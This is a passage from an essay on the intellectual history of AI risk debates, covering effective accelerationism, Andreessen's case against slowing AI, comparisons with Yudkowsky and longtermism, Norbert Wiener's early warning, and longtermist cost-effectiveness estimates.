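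Effective accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. Their movement formed on Twitter around 2022, and its name plays on "effective altruism". The investor Marc Andreessen, one of its best-known supporters, wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the preventable deaths a form of murder. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a longtermist obligation. But Andreessen's examples are deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, and ordinary concern for people living now or soon is reason enough to prevent those. Yudkowsky had once given the same kind of reason to hurry.

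Andreessen's conclusion depends on how dangerous AI is, even if only living people count. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly 0.015% of the world's population. Even if AI could prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives overall if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.015 percentage points. Much of Andreessen's disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about the chance of disaster, which Andreessen thinks is very low.

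In a comparison on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Torres found that effective accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. The two groups give very different advice. The accelerationists resemble the young Yudkowsky, who also wanted speed and distrusted regulation, more than today's Yudkowsky does, but this does not prove that they learned from his early plans. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) places them in a different lineage, with the "Californian Ideology" that critics described in the 1990s, a mixture of free-market politics and faith in technology as a route to personal freedom. On its account, longtermism can either restrain or encourage the pursuit of AGI.

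People outside this intellectual family have also reached some of its conclusions. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines were bringing the catastrophe of machine dominance nearer. He wrote this 28 years before the Extropians started their magazine, so people could fear superhuman machines without Extropian ideas.

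The argument for longtermism does not depend on AI either. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population, 10<sup>14</sup> people, spending $100 on pandemic preparation saves 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than spending it on bednets. But if there is at least a 1% chance that people will last for Parfit's billion years, with ten billion alive in each century, the expected number of future lives is at least 10<sup>15</sup>. The same $100 then saves at least 0.2 lives, eight times as many as bednets. This version still relies on a guess about how much the spending would reduce the risk, but it does not require superintelligence, conscious programs or settlements in space.
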